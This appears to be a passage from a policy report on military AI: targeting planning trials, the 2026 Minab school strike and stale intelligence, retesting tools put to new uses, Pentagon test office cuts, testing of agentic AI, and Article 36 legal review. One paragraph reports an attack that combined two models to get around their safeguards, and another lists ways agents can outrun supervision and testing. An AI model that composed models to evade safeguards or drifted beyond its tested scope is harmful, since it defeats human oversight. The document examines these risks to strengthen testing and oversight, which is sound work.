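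There is much less military evidence of this kind. Arquilla describes a 2019 wargame at Fort Benning in which a small force that used AI to run its reconnaissance soundly beat a much larger attacker. That was only one game, and it provides little evidence of how often anyone caught the AI's mistakes.

### The Air Force's planning trials

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of trials, called DASH, in which software developers had two weeks to build planning tools for battle managers. Breaking Defense reports that, according to the Air Force, AI made planning seven times faster in the first trial, with no more mistakes than humans made.

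In the second trial, DASH-2, AI wrote ten plans in eight seconds. Six companies and an Air Force team watched human crews at work, then built tools around what the crews seemed to need to match aircraft and weapons to a given set of targets. Human-only teams then competed against teams with the software.

Major General Robert Claude, who helped to lead the work, gave an example of what went wrong. The software might choose a weapon with an infrared seeker for a target under cloud, which the seeker would have trouble detecting. The target and type of weapon are right, so a reviewer who doesn't think to ask about the weather will probably approve the plan. An absurd plan would be much safer because any reviewer could reject it at a glance.

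These errors may be easy to fix. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later versions to take such factors into account. He also said that a tool for real operations would need more than two weeks of coding. Neither account gives the share of AI or human plans that were unworkable, so it is unclear which side made more errors in the trial. The trial does show that reviewers will need enough expertise to make the plans themselves, and enough time to apply it.

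The two trials are also a small example of reuse. Good results on the first planning task did not carry over to the second, even though the trials were part of the same programme and took place within a few months of each other.

### The Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Operators made fatal mistakes with automated systems long before the current tools existed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry write that the batteries ran in a largely automatic mode that conditioned operators to trust their output. A Defense Science Board task force later found that operators had no way to question the sensor data once the system's assumptions no longer held.

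According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot system classified the returning Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that label covered many such missiles from around the world, and the investigators thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising generic threats and spent too little time on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed as well, which removed the check that might have saved it.

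A battery crew under attack may be killed if it waits to be certain that a missile is real. A fast answer can therefore be worth more than a well-checked one, as with the warnings that the special operations team sent to its aircraft. This argument for speed is much weaker when the target is a building, because it will still be there the next day and there is time to check.

The crew of the USS *Vincennes* made a different mistake in July 1988, when the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger plane, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's combat system had correctly recorded the plane as climbing. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them, and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had under four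 minutes to decide whether to fire after learning that the plane might be a threat.

The crew of the *Vincennes* would have done better to believe the computer's altitude reading, so their error was not automation bias. Telling people to trust machines less would have helped only the Patriot crew, who needed a reason to doubt the machine's label. The *Vincennes* crew needed a display that made the aircraft's climb hard to misread, and both crews needed more time.

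### Records kept for another purpose

Reviewers in a hurry rely more on what is already in the database. An intelligence agency may list a compound only because it keeps an inventory of military sites. An entry several years old is good enough for that, and an analyst who wants to know more can check its date and ask for a new picture. A merged platform imports the entry along with thousands of others and may show it as a symbol on a map or a line in a ranked list. If the display leaves out the date of the last check, reviewers can't tell a site checked yesterday from one last checked ten years ago.

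Suppose a share *c* of the listed sites changes use each year. After *t* years without a check, the share of entries still correct is

(1 − *c*)^*t*.

If *c* is 2 percent, about 18 in every 100 entries are wrong after ten years. Software that reads and ranks all 100 perfectly will still pass on those errors.

Merging can also make one old entry look like several pieces of evidence. A symbol on the map, a written summary and a high place in the target ranking may all come from the same record. A reviewer with 14 minutes may take their agreement as confirmation, although it adds no new evidence.

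But merging is also one of the best ways to find such errors, because it can put an old entry beside a newer one that contradicts it. Separate human-run databases have a poor record of catching them. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that the databases used to check the target did not have the embassy's current location.

### The school in Minab

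On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) calls this the deadliest reported strike of the war. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults.

The evidence that the United States hit the school is strong, although the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), citing three sources, reports that the first two stages of the military's damage assessment pointed to US responsibility within a week. President Trump blamed Iran in March. Lotz's *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (2026) reports that Admiral Cooper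 told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, and that Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose".

Most of what is known about the cause comes from anonymous officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who spoke to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises their account. US databases had listed the compound for years as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Commercial satellite images, which outsiders can check, suggest that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the neighbouring base by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch, brightly painted walls and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

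One analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The people who built the strike package never saw the notes. If this is right, the military had the information it needed seven years before the strike, but the platform meant to bring intelligence together did not contain it.

The role of AI is much less certain. The officials said that the site went into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours. Some Central Command staff relied too much on the system, the officials said, and expected it to flag old records or contradictions. It isn't clear why they expected this. If the account is accurate, they were using Maven to check data quality, which nobody has shown it could do at the time. That would be reuse caused only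 by a mistaken belief about what the tool did, without any new software, sensor or theatre.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies, but didn't say how many or give a rate of false alarms. The change suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier software was defective.

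*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, June 2026) reported that Dario Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and said a human makes the final decision. His statement is not evidence either way, because Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its models.

Arquilla treats AI's use of old data as the accepted explanation, and O'Connor calls the strike an AI-linked miscalculation. Kane and Chaudhry, who are more careful and probably right, think the evidence so far points to wider failures in the targeting system, including old intelligence and disconnected databases, rather than a discrete AI error. None of these writers says that a detector mistook the school for a barracks or that a language model invented a fact about it. Software that ranked the site highly may have done what its users asked, because the record it used described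 a military base.

Speed is also only a partial explanation. Bloomberg's sources said that the demand for more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours reduced the time for further confirmation. But the entry had apparently been wrong since at least 2017 and had gone uncorrected through years of peacetime work. Another hour of review would have helped only if someone had used it to check a recent image or search for the school's name. The people most likely to do that worked on preventing civilian harm, but Central Command's team for this had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

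Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. He also said armed forces don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

A United Nations fact-finding mission published the first official findings in September. Lotz reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime, specifically an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and Torpey quotes it as saying the failure "went beyond mere negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and American officials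 did not reply to the mission's request for information. The mission's finding concerns the duty to verify targets, which would apply equally to a target list drawn up by hand.

The Pentagon has not published its own findings. Investigators sent them to Central Command in April, according to CNN. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers were calling for their release. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months, but it was still unpublished on 26 November, when O'Connor's article came out.

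The delay may also have affected later strikes. CNN's sources said that as of early July the military had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. They also said Central Command had restricted access to interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, even though the interviews could have helped commanders still striking Iran avoid the same mistake. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and needed more time because the failures went back years. That may justify a slow final report, but the military could have told commanders much sooner to check the age of every record on their target lists.

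## Testing and approval when the use changes

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old records before the Minab strike, though nobody has shown that it could. Armed forces have a procedure that should prevent such mistakes, in which they write down what a system must do and test that it does so before units depend on it. They follow this procedure for new products but may not repeat it when they put an old product to a new use.

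### From requirement to fielding

In simplified form, an American system goes through five stages. The requirement states what the system must do and in what conditions, such as finding 90 percent of trucks in daylight colour video over dry, open country. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the system meets the requirement. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it on realistic missions, ideally against people playing the enemy. Security accreditation ends with an authority to operate, which is permission to run on a government network. In fielding, units receive the system with training and support. These stages often overlap, and smaller purchases may skip some of them.

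According to the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, developmental tests on data kept out of training can catch a model that performs below the required level. Operational tests can reveal harmful effects of the environment, which may mean the model needs retraining.

Suppose a truck detector has passed all five stages, and a unit then takes it to a snowy front and connects it to a thermal camera.

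| Stage | What it established for the old use | Why the new use may get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The task and the conditions to test | The unit already has the tool, so nobody writes a new requirement |
| Developmental test | The model finds enough trucks in unseen images | The software hasn't changed, so nobody schedules a test |
| Operational test | Troops can do the mission with it | The old report is still on file under the same product name |
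| Security accreditation | The risk to the network is acceptable | The permission is still valid |
| Fielding | Users have the tool and know how to work it | The users are the same people |

Nobody has to break a rule for this to happen. The missing requirement does the most damage, because testers measure everything else against it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found civilian tools that had missed some of these stages. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases, too few to represent the whole government. One agency bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier included a chatbot that the agency had not required. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought an AI planning tool through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. As a result, FEMA could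 not make the supplier test the tool after the award.

FEMA also used a model to detect disaster damage in aerial images. Its staff found that the model was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate on images from regions outside its training data. They advised the supplier on how to improve it but kept no record of what they had learned, and no policy required them to write it down for later users. FEMA then kept the supplier on for another 12 months, and GAO warned that staff in other parts of the country might never hear about these problems. FEMA has since retired the tool.

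### The loss of Ariane 5

Engineers had this problem long before machine learning. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to software reused from the successful Ariane 4 in the unit that measured the rocket's motion. The software converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had left the conversion unprotected because the number could not get that large on Ariane 4's flight path. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, so the number overflowed and the unit shut down. The backup unit, running the same software, had just failed in the same way.

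Ariane 4's flights were good evidence that the software worked, but only on Ariane 4's flight path. The specification for the inertial reference unit didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory, and tests of the complete guidance system used simulated output in place of the real unit. Investigators later reproduced the failure by running the software with that trajectory, so a test on the ground could have saved the rocket. A truck detector is a harder case because it doesn't shut down when conditions change, so the people using it may take months to notice how many trucks the detector is missing.

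### Permission to run is not proof of performance

The review for an authority to operate checks whether software creates an unacceptable security risk to the network. It doesn't measure accuracy, so a detector that misses every truck in the snow can pass if it is properly patched and doesn't leak data, and an accurate one can fail because of a weak password system. Kane and Chaudhry want the Pentagon to keep this review separate from capability evaluation, which tests whether a tool does what its supplier says, in which conditions, and how it fails.

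The two are easy to confuse because people call a tool "approved" after either one. The confusion is probably worst with large platforms. Maven, for example, has taken over the work of several older systems, so users can reach many functions through one login. Adding a function to such a platform may require only a small change to the platform's security paperwork, even if the new function's task is unrelated to the existing ones.

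Security review is also the stage with the best case for going faster. Kane and Chaudhry write that a single authorisation can take 12 to 18 months. If a supplier issues a new model every three months, the one under review is four to six versions old by the time reviewers finish. Congress has told the armed services to accept one another's reviews, but no respondent to a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers reported getting an authorisation in under six months. Accepting another service's review often still meant repeating it in full.

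Kane and Chaudhry propose provisional security approval with continuous monitoring for models that change quickly, provided that an independent capability evaluation remains compulsory. They also think a model shouldn't be used in a targeting cell until someone has compared its accuracy with that of human analysts. This seems right, because monitoring can detect that a model is leaking data but can't detect errors such as mistaking sheds for trucks.

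### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. The office gives lawmakers an assessment of new weapons that is independent of the people developing or buying them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that was redundant or not required by law. His memo also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

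He cut the office's civilian posts by more than half, although accounts of the cut often say that he halved the office. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that they fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The breakdown by department in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to only 89 posts before the cut, but it also shows 30 afterwards. By January 2026 the total had risen to 45, but the recovery was uneven. The group that covers land warfare went from 19 posts to four, and then to five.

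The office also oversees fewer programmes. GAO counted 265 on its list in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025. (Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before the cuts, but GAO's yearly figures suggest that it is the number afterwards.) The Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of the programmes that left the list, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight, so the drop doesn't mean that 92 programmes escaped testing. But the remaining staff told GAO that they now had more programmes each, or programmes in fields they didn't know well, and that weapons with undocumented faults were more likely to reach troops.

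Oversight is thin for programmes that take a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. The Pentagon's testing office received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand its work on them. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that only 15 of roughly 110 were on the office's list by February 2026. Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that two members of Congress demanded an explanation in August after the office removed all its public reports from its website.

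The cuts probably had little direct effect on most reuse of intelligence tools. Even at full strength, an office overseeing 265 programmes would not have noticed a brigade connecting its truck detector to a different camera. But the office was one of the few places in the Pentagon with independent experts who could have worked out how to test such changes, and it lost many of them just as general-purpose models were spreading.

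The Pentagon also has an office for responsible AI, which has taken on some of this work. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry write that the office began to develop clearer test procedures in the spring, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and an order to return to in-person work.

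### Thirty days to adopt a new model

Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive requirements for testing, contracts and hiring that aren't set by law. The strategy also required the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, but left the details of how to do so for later.

Useful testing might be possible in 30 days. The unit described earlier, with 20 tasks, five languages and four kinds of source, needed 40,000 graded examples. If one specialist can grade 200 a day, grading them all in 30 days would take about seven specialists working every day. A large headquarters could manage that for an important model, but most units could not, and the work starts again with the next release. A quick common test would therefore have to leave most tasks untested, and users would need to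 know which ones.

The June memorandum makes assurance one of its four pillars. It says AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and comply with law and policy. These aims are sensible, but they mean little until someone specifies the task the AI will perform. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum gave no office responsibility for assurance and no money for it, yet required agencies to deploy new models within a month. It did order standard test methods, a plan for computing power and a reserve of outside experts, and they think all three would speed up adoption if Congress paid for them.

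Congress's defence law for the 2026 fiscal year had already authorised a sandbox (a protected environment where testers can try out AI systems), an evaluation team with members from across the department, and a subcommittee to decide who answers for AI oversight. By August the deadlines for all three had passed and none of them existed, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The Pentagon had also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. This suggests that waiving rules had not been enough to make adoption fast.

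### The case against the old procedures

Hegseth argued that the test office duplicated other work and slowed the delivery of good weapons. He expected the changes to save $300 million a year. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, makes a similar case for that office's move under the department's chief technology officer. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), he said the move was a great opportunity "to move much more quickly".

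The concern about delay is reasonable. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new. For three years, the Army refused software that its brigades preferred. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise most of what followed, say that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal. GAO found that reorganising the test office streamlined some processes. Soldiers can also die while a useful tool awaits approval, although nobody has published an estimate of how often that happens.

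The old test policies weren't especially good for finding faults either. In another audit, GAO compared the Pentagon's policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test repeatedly and keep asking users for feedback. The rules for software and urgent needs included some of these practices, but the rules for major weapons and the middle tier, which account for most of the money, largely did not. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

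Early, repeated tests would suit reuse much better than one large test at the end and might also be faster, but they need testers. Waiving a requirement saves the time needed to meet it. That is a clear gain if the requirement was a form nobody read, but if it was a trial on local images, the unit will instead learn how the tool performs there from the tool's mistakes in use. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* accepted that cuts to DOD testing could speed up the delivery of weapons, but they worried about losing a tester with no stake in the result.

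### What auditors found about Maven

GAO's audit of AI purchases covers the contracts for Maven but gives no accuracy results. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told the auditors that the Pentagon first paid for Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted the new capability as quickly as possible. The officials later found that they couldn't hold suppliers to weekly deliveries that the contracts didn't define. They are now adding measures of model performance before they award follow-on contracts.

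Starting without a written requirement left Maven free to change direction and let the team buy small trials from several suppliers before committing to larger contracts. But it also left Maven without written limits, so nobody could have identified when it went beyond its tested use. XVIII Airborne Corps made up for this with its own exercises and tests, but commands that received the finished system later benefited from this testing only if their task and terrain were similar.

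The new performance measures should help, provided they specify the conditions. A measure such as "finds 80 percent of vehicles" would let a supplier pass on desert images and deliver the same model to a unit in the Arctic. NIST, the US standards agency, told GAO that no well-defined universal tests for AI exist yet, because AI services are so varied and complex. The Pentagon will therefore have to write much of this detail itself for each use.

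### Testing agents in command and control

The newest systems, AI agents, are hard to test even in a well-run programme. An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal through a series of steps, choosing which sources to search and which software to operate. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether current methods could support that promise.

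The paper collects 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and draws on interviews with a dozen experts. It identifies what each practice assumes about the system under test, finds eight assumptions in total, and argues that AI agents weaken all of them.

| What current tests assume | What an agent may do |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | Make up new sequences of actions as it works |
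| Testers know what inputs the system will receive | Choose its own sources |
| The connected systems stay the same | Gain tools, databases and other agents after approval |
| Repeated runs vary around a stable pattern | Let a small early difference change every later step |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Behave differently because of what it has stored in memory |
| The objective stays fixed | Reorder its priorities as the situation changes |
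| Parts that work alone will work together | Pass free text to other agents in forms that nobody specified |
| A person can understand the system and intervene in time | Work too fast or unpredictably for its supervisor |

Richard and colleagues describe assurance as a claim about a system, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. Even when an agent's test results are accurate and the claim is clear, the argument can fail because the system in the field no longer matches the one tested. The argument also fails when a unit takes a truck detector to a snowy front, but an agent can stop matching the tested system without anyone moving it.

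An agent's memory can change its behaviour after testing. In one hypothetical case, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval force and carries it over from one watch to the next. It stores its guesses alongside its observations without marking which is which. After a month, its behaviour depends partly on guesses it had not yet made when it was tested. The software's version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Erasing the memory would restore the tested system but remove the continuity that the navy wanted.

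### Why testers can't list every military situation

Testers don't try every possible input. They usually divide inputs into classes that the system should treat alike, then test a few from each. For a truck detector, "trucks at midday on dry ground" is a reasonable class, although the earlier results on thermal cameras show that a system can behave unexpectedly even within such a class.

This is much harder for an agent that helps command forces. Richard and colleagues give the example of software that recommends moving units. One recommendation transfers a maintenance unit from one support area to another. Another reassigns the unit that is screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts by type of action would put both in the class "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one. To separate them, the tester has to know the plan, the timing and the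 enemy's position, which differ in every battle.

The number of possible sequences also grows very quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent chooses among ten actions at each of eight steps. It can then follow 10⁸, or 100 million, different paths. Testing them all at one per second would take more than three years, though many of them would be absurd. The enemy's possible moves multiply the total further.

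Makers of self-driving cars deal with a similar problem by declaring an operational design domain, a list of the road types, speeds and weather in which the car is supposed to work. They then sample test scenarios from within it. Richard and colleagues think military testers could borrow the idea, but that it would transfer imperfectly. Military tools, unlike cars, face an enemy who has every reason to look for situations that testers left out.

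Testing each part of a system separately doesn't show that the parts are safe together. In one experiment, two models each complied with fewer than 3 percent of an attacker's requests, but by combining them the attacker got unsafe results 43 percent of the time. The attacker chose the combination deliberately, so the figure doesn't predict how often a military system would fail.

Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims about agents, for example that an agent works in one advisory role under stated conditions, or that software will block certain actions before the agent can carry them out. However, they inferred agents' weaknesses from the properties of agents and didn't test a military system. Many of the remedies come from very recent research, and classified programmes may be further ahead. The analysis doesn't cover ordinary detectors, which don't choose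 their own sources or accumulate memories.

### The British directive

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on AI, calls for regular review and testing of reliability, particularly as systems learn or "are deployed in new contexts". A November 2024 directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, turned the policy's principles into instructions for the ministry. The ministry's main organisations have senior officers responsible for AI. One aim of testing, under the ministry's 2026 definition, which Richard and colleagues adopt, is to assure that systems are safe and fit for purpose, so a tool given a new purpose would need to be assessed again.

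The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles came close to this. Under them, AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be tested within those uses. This only implies that the tests don't cover other uses, whereas the British policy explicitly mentions use in a new context. Either policy can fail if nobody notices that the context is new. For example, a British unit that takes its usual software to a different coast may see this as an ordinary deployment.

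### Events that should trigger a new test

Instructions would be easier to follow if they listed specific events. Most of the events that matter leave the version number unchanged.

| Event | Does the tool's version number change? | Who is likely to know first |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier issues a new model | Yes | The supplier |
| The camera, or the software inside it, changes | No | The camera's maintenance crew |
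| The unit moves, or the season changes | No | The unit |
| The enemy changes its camouflage or code words | No | Analysts |
| Reports start going to a targeting cell | No | The commander |
| Reviewers lose time or experience | No | The shift supervisor |
| An agent gains a tool, a data source or another agent | Perhaps | The system's administrator |
| An agent's memory grows, or dirt builds up on a lens | No | Possibly nobody |

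Most of the people in the last column don't work for the test office, and they may not know that the events they would report affect a detector. A maintenance crew that updates a camera will think of it as camera work, but the National Academies list such updates among the causes of input shift. Each tool's approval could therefore list these events and the person to tell.

A list of changes doesn't help when nobody notices the change, so an approval also needs an expiry date. For agents, Richard and colleagues suggest that the operator also keep a frozen copy of the approved system, occasionally give it the same inputs as the live one, and compare the results. A growing difference would reopen the approval even if nobody had declared a change. This comparison would not detect a new theatre, however, since both copies could be wrong about the snow in the same way.

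It is harder to decide how large a change must be to require a new test. If every cloudy day required one, units would soon ignore the rule. Richard and colleagues call this threshold a primary unresolved issue. American medical device regulators let a manufacturer agree with them in advance on a range of changes that need no further review. Under a similar plan, units could move a truck detector from one desert to another without a new test, but not from a desert to a city. Smaller changes should require a test when the output goes to a targeting cell.

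Some uses are too urgent to test for first, as when the special operations crews improvised their warning tool on the first day of the war with Iran. A commander could approve such a tool for one task for, say, 30 days, and name someone to record its errors. To keep using the tool after that, the crews would have to show the record, and anyone who wanted the tool for another task could read it first.

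## Legal review of tools that are not classed as weapons

Separately from performance testing, lawyers have to decide whether an armed force may use a tool. The main duty to hold such legal reviews comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The reviewers can approve it, with or without conditions, or reject it.

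*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) reports that more than 170 states have joined the protocol, but cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. The true number may be higher, since states usually keep their reviews secret.

Neither the United States nor Israel has joined Additional Protocol I, so its Article 36 does not bind them by treaty. Both review new weapons anyway. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 has become customary law, which would also bind states outside the treaty. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not say that it must conduct them.

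Buchan finds another basis for reviews in the Geneva Conventions, which both countries have joined. The Conventions require states to "respect and ensure respect" for the law of war, and he argues that a state can't do that without checking new weapons, means and methods before its forces use them. This duty is narrower than Article 36, which also applies during research and development and covers other international law, such as human rights treaties.

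### Whether intelligence software counts

The protocol doesn't define "weapon", "means" or "method". Lawyers broadly agree that a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, and that a weapon system includes the parts needed to carry them out. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, say that a review of a missile must consider its targeting sensor. An analyst's image sorter is not part of any missile, so it needs a review only if it is a means or method of warfare.

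One common definition of a means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Buchan thinks this definition excludes software for mapping terrain or navigating, but includes Lavender and the Gospel because they help people identify whom or what to attack. He thinks they count even though a person makes the final decision. A 2022 blog post published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes a similar distinction for cyber tools, between passively collecting information and using it for active disruption.

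Some commentators go further and would require legal review of any surveillance system that collects and processes information used in targeting. That seems too broad to be practical, since almost any military camera, database or translation program could qualify. A narrower proposal, summarised in the Asser Institute's *New publication on Article 36 and AI Decision-Support Systems*, would require review only if an item makes the law of war harder to apply, is integral to military decisions, significantly affects operations and contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

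The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats AI built into a weapon as a means of warfare, and AI that influences how forces use weapons as a method of warfare. The ICRC also wants states to review tools that support detention, which could include face search at a checkpoint.

States have not settled whether tools that are not classed as weapons require legal review. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a report for the Swedish research institute SIPRI, compares decision-support software with weapons that select and attack targets without further human action.

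| | Autonomous weapon | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| When a person makes the legal judgement | Before activating the weapon | After seeing the output |
| How a false identification causes harm | The weapon attacks | A person believes the output and acts on it |
| Main legal concern | The judgement may be out of date when the weapon attacks | The person may rely too heavily on the output |
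| Article 36 review | Clearly required | Disputed |

They warn that decision-support systems and autonomous weapons can be hard to tell apart in practice. If a decision-support system automatically points a weapon at each target it recommends, and the operator approves every recommendation, the system works much like an autonomous weapon. A classification based on the product's name would not reflect this change.

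### An image sorter joins the targeting workflow

Suppose a state that has joined Additional Protocol I buys a truck detector to sort drone video, and analysts use it to choose which clips to watch first. The state's lawyers may not review the detector at all. If they do, they will probably learn little about whether it is suitable for targeting, because an Article 36 review covers a tool's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse.

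A year later, a brigade connects the detector to software that sends coordinates to its artillery. The detector has the same code and makes the same errors, but its reports now affect what the guns fire at. It fits Buchan's definition of a means of warfare and the ICRC's description of a method. It probably meets the four criteria too, since the label "truck" does not establish that the truck is a lawful target. An American brigade might still not need a review, because US policy covers only weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 US Army regulation that Buchan cites limited weapon systems to components that directly injure people or damage property.

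Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, call this kind of change "intention creep" and use Project Maven as their example. They argue that an approval for video analysis may not cover targeting, so the new function needs a new review. The argument is sound for states that have joined the protocol. For the United States, it depends on their view that Article 36 is arguably customary law, a view the US government rejects. They also do not say whether American lawyers reviewed Maven for its original use in video analysis.

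A new review would be most useful for the conditions it could attach. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which it works. For the truck detector, the conditions might be daylight, dry open country and separate evidence of what each truck is carrying. If the army writes these conditions into its rules of engagement, a unit that uses the detector in snow is disobeying orders as well as taking a technical risk.

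Reviewers can't write such conditions without test results they understand. Buchan warns that a system's good record of distinguishing between soldiers and civilians may be "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain it.

The protocol doesn't say who must conduct the review. A commander in the field could do it with a legal adviser, which would suit a brigade that connects its detector to the artillery during a war. But Buchan doubts that the commander and adviser would have enough technical knowledge to review a complex AI system, or enough expertise in areas such as human rights law.

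### Retrained models and new theatres

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, means and methods. Buchan thinks that an existing system becomes new when somebody makes a material change to it. If a state modifies software that defends its own networks so that it can attack an enemy's, lawyers must review it again, but they need not do so if engineers make a drone lighter to save fuel. The ICRC says that states must update a review whenever they use a decision-support system in a new way, or modify it so that its function or effects change. Applied to the truck detector, the two tests would probably give these answers:

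| Change | Buchan | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Its reports start going to the artillery | New review | New review |
| Engineers retrain it to find the same trucks more reliably | No new review | New review only if its effects change |
| Engineers retrain it to find missile launchers for the artillery | New review | New review |
| The unit takes it to a snowy front | Unclear, because the tool itself is the same | Probably a new review |

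Assaad and Dorsey argue that models may need continuous or repeated review if they keep changing after deployment, and Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan rejects a general duty of continuous review. He has a practical point, because few states seem to review each weapon even once.

*Techno-Legal Tinkering in War* (Klonowska, 2026), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with American and Dutch military practitioners, describes software engineers who work near the front and keep adjusting and retraining models as their performance varies. Klonowska argues that this also changes the law in practice, because commanders get used to the models' flaws and gradually change what they consider reasonable in an attack.

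A material-change test could easily miss a change of purpose that happens over several updates. One update might add covered trucks to a detector, the next fuel tankers, the next missile launchers, and a later one might rank everything it finds by threat. Each update seems small, but together they turn an image sorter into a tool for choosing targets. Reviewers would notice the change if they compared each version with the last one they had approved, rather than with the one just before it.

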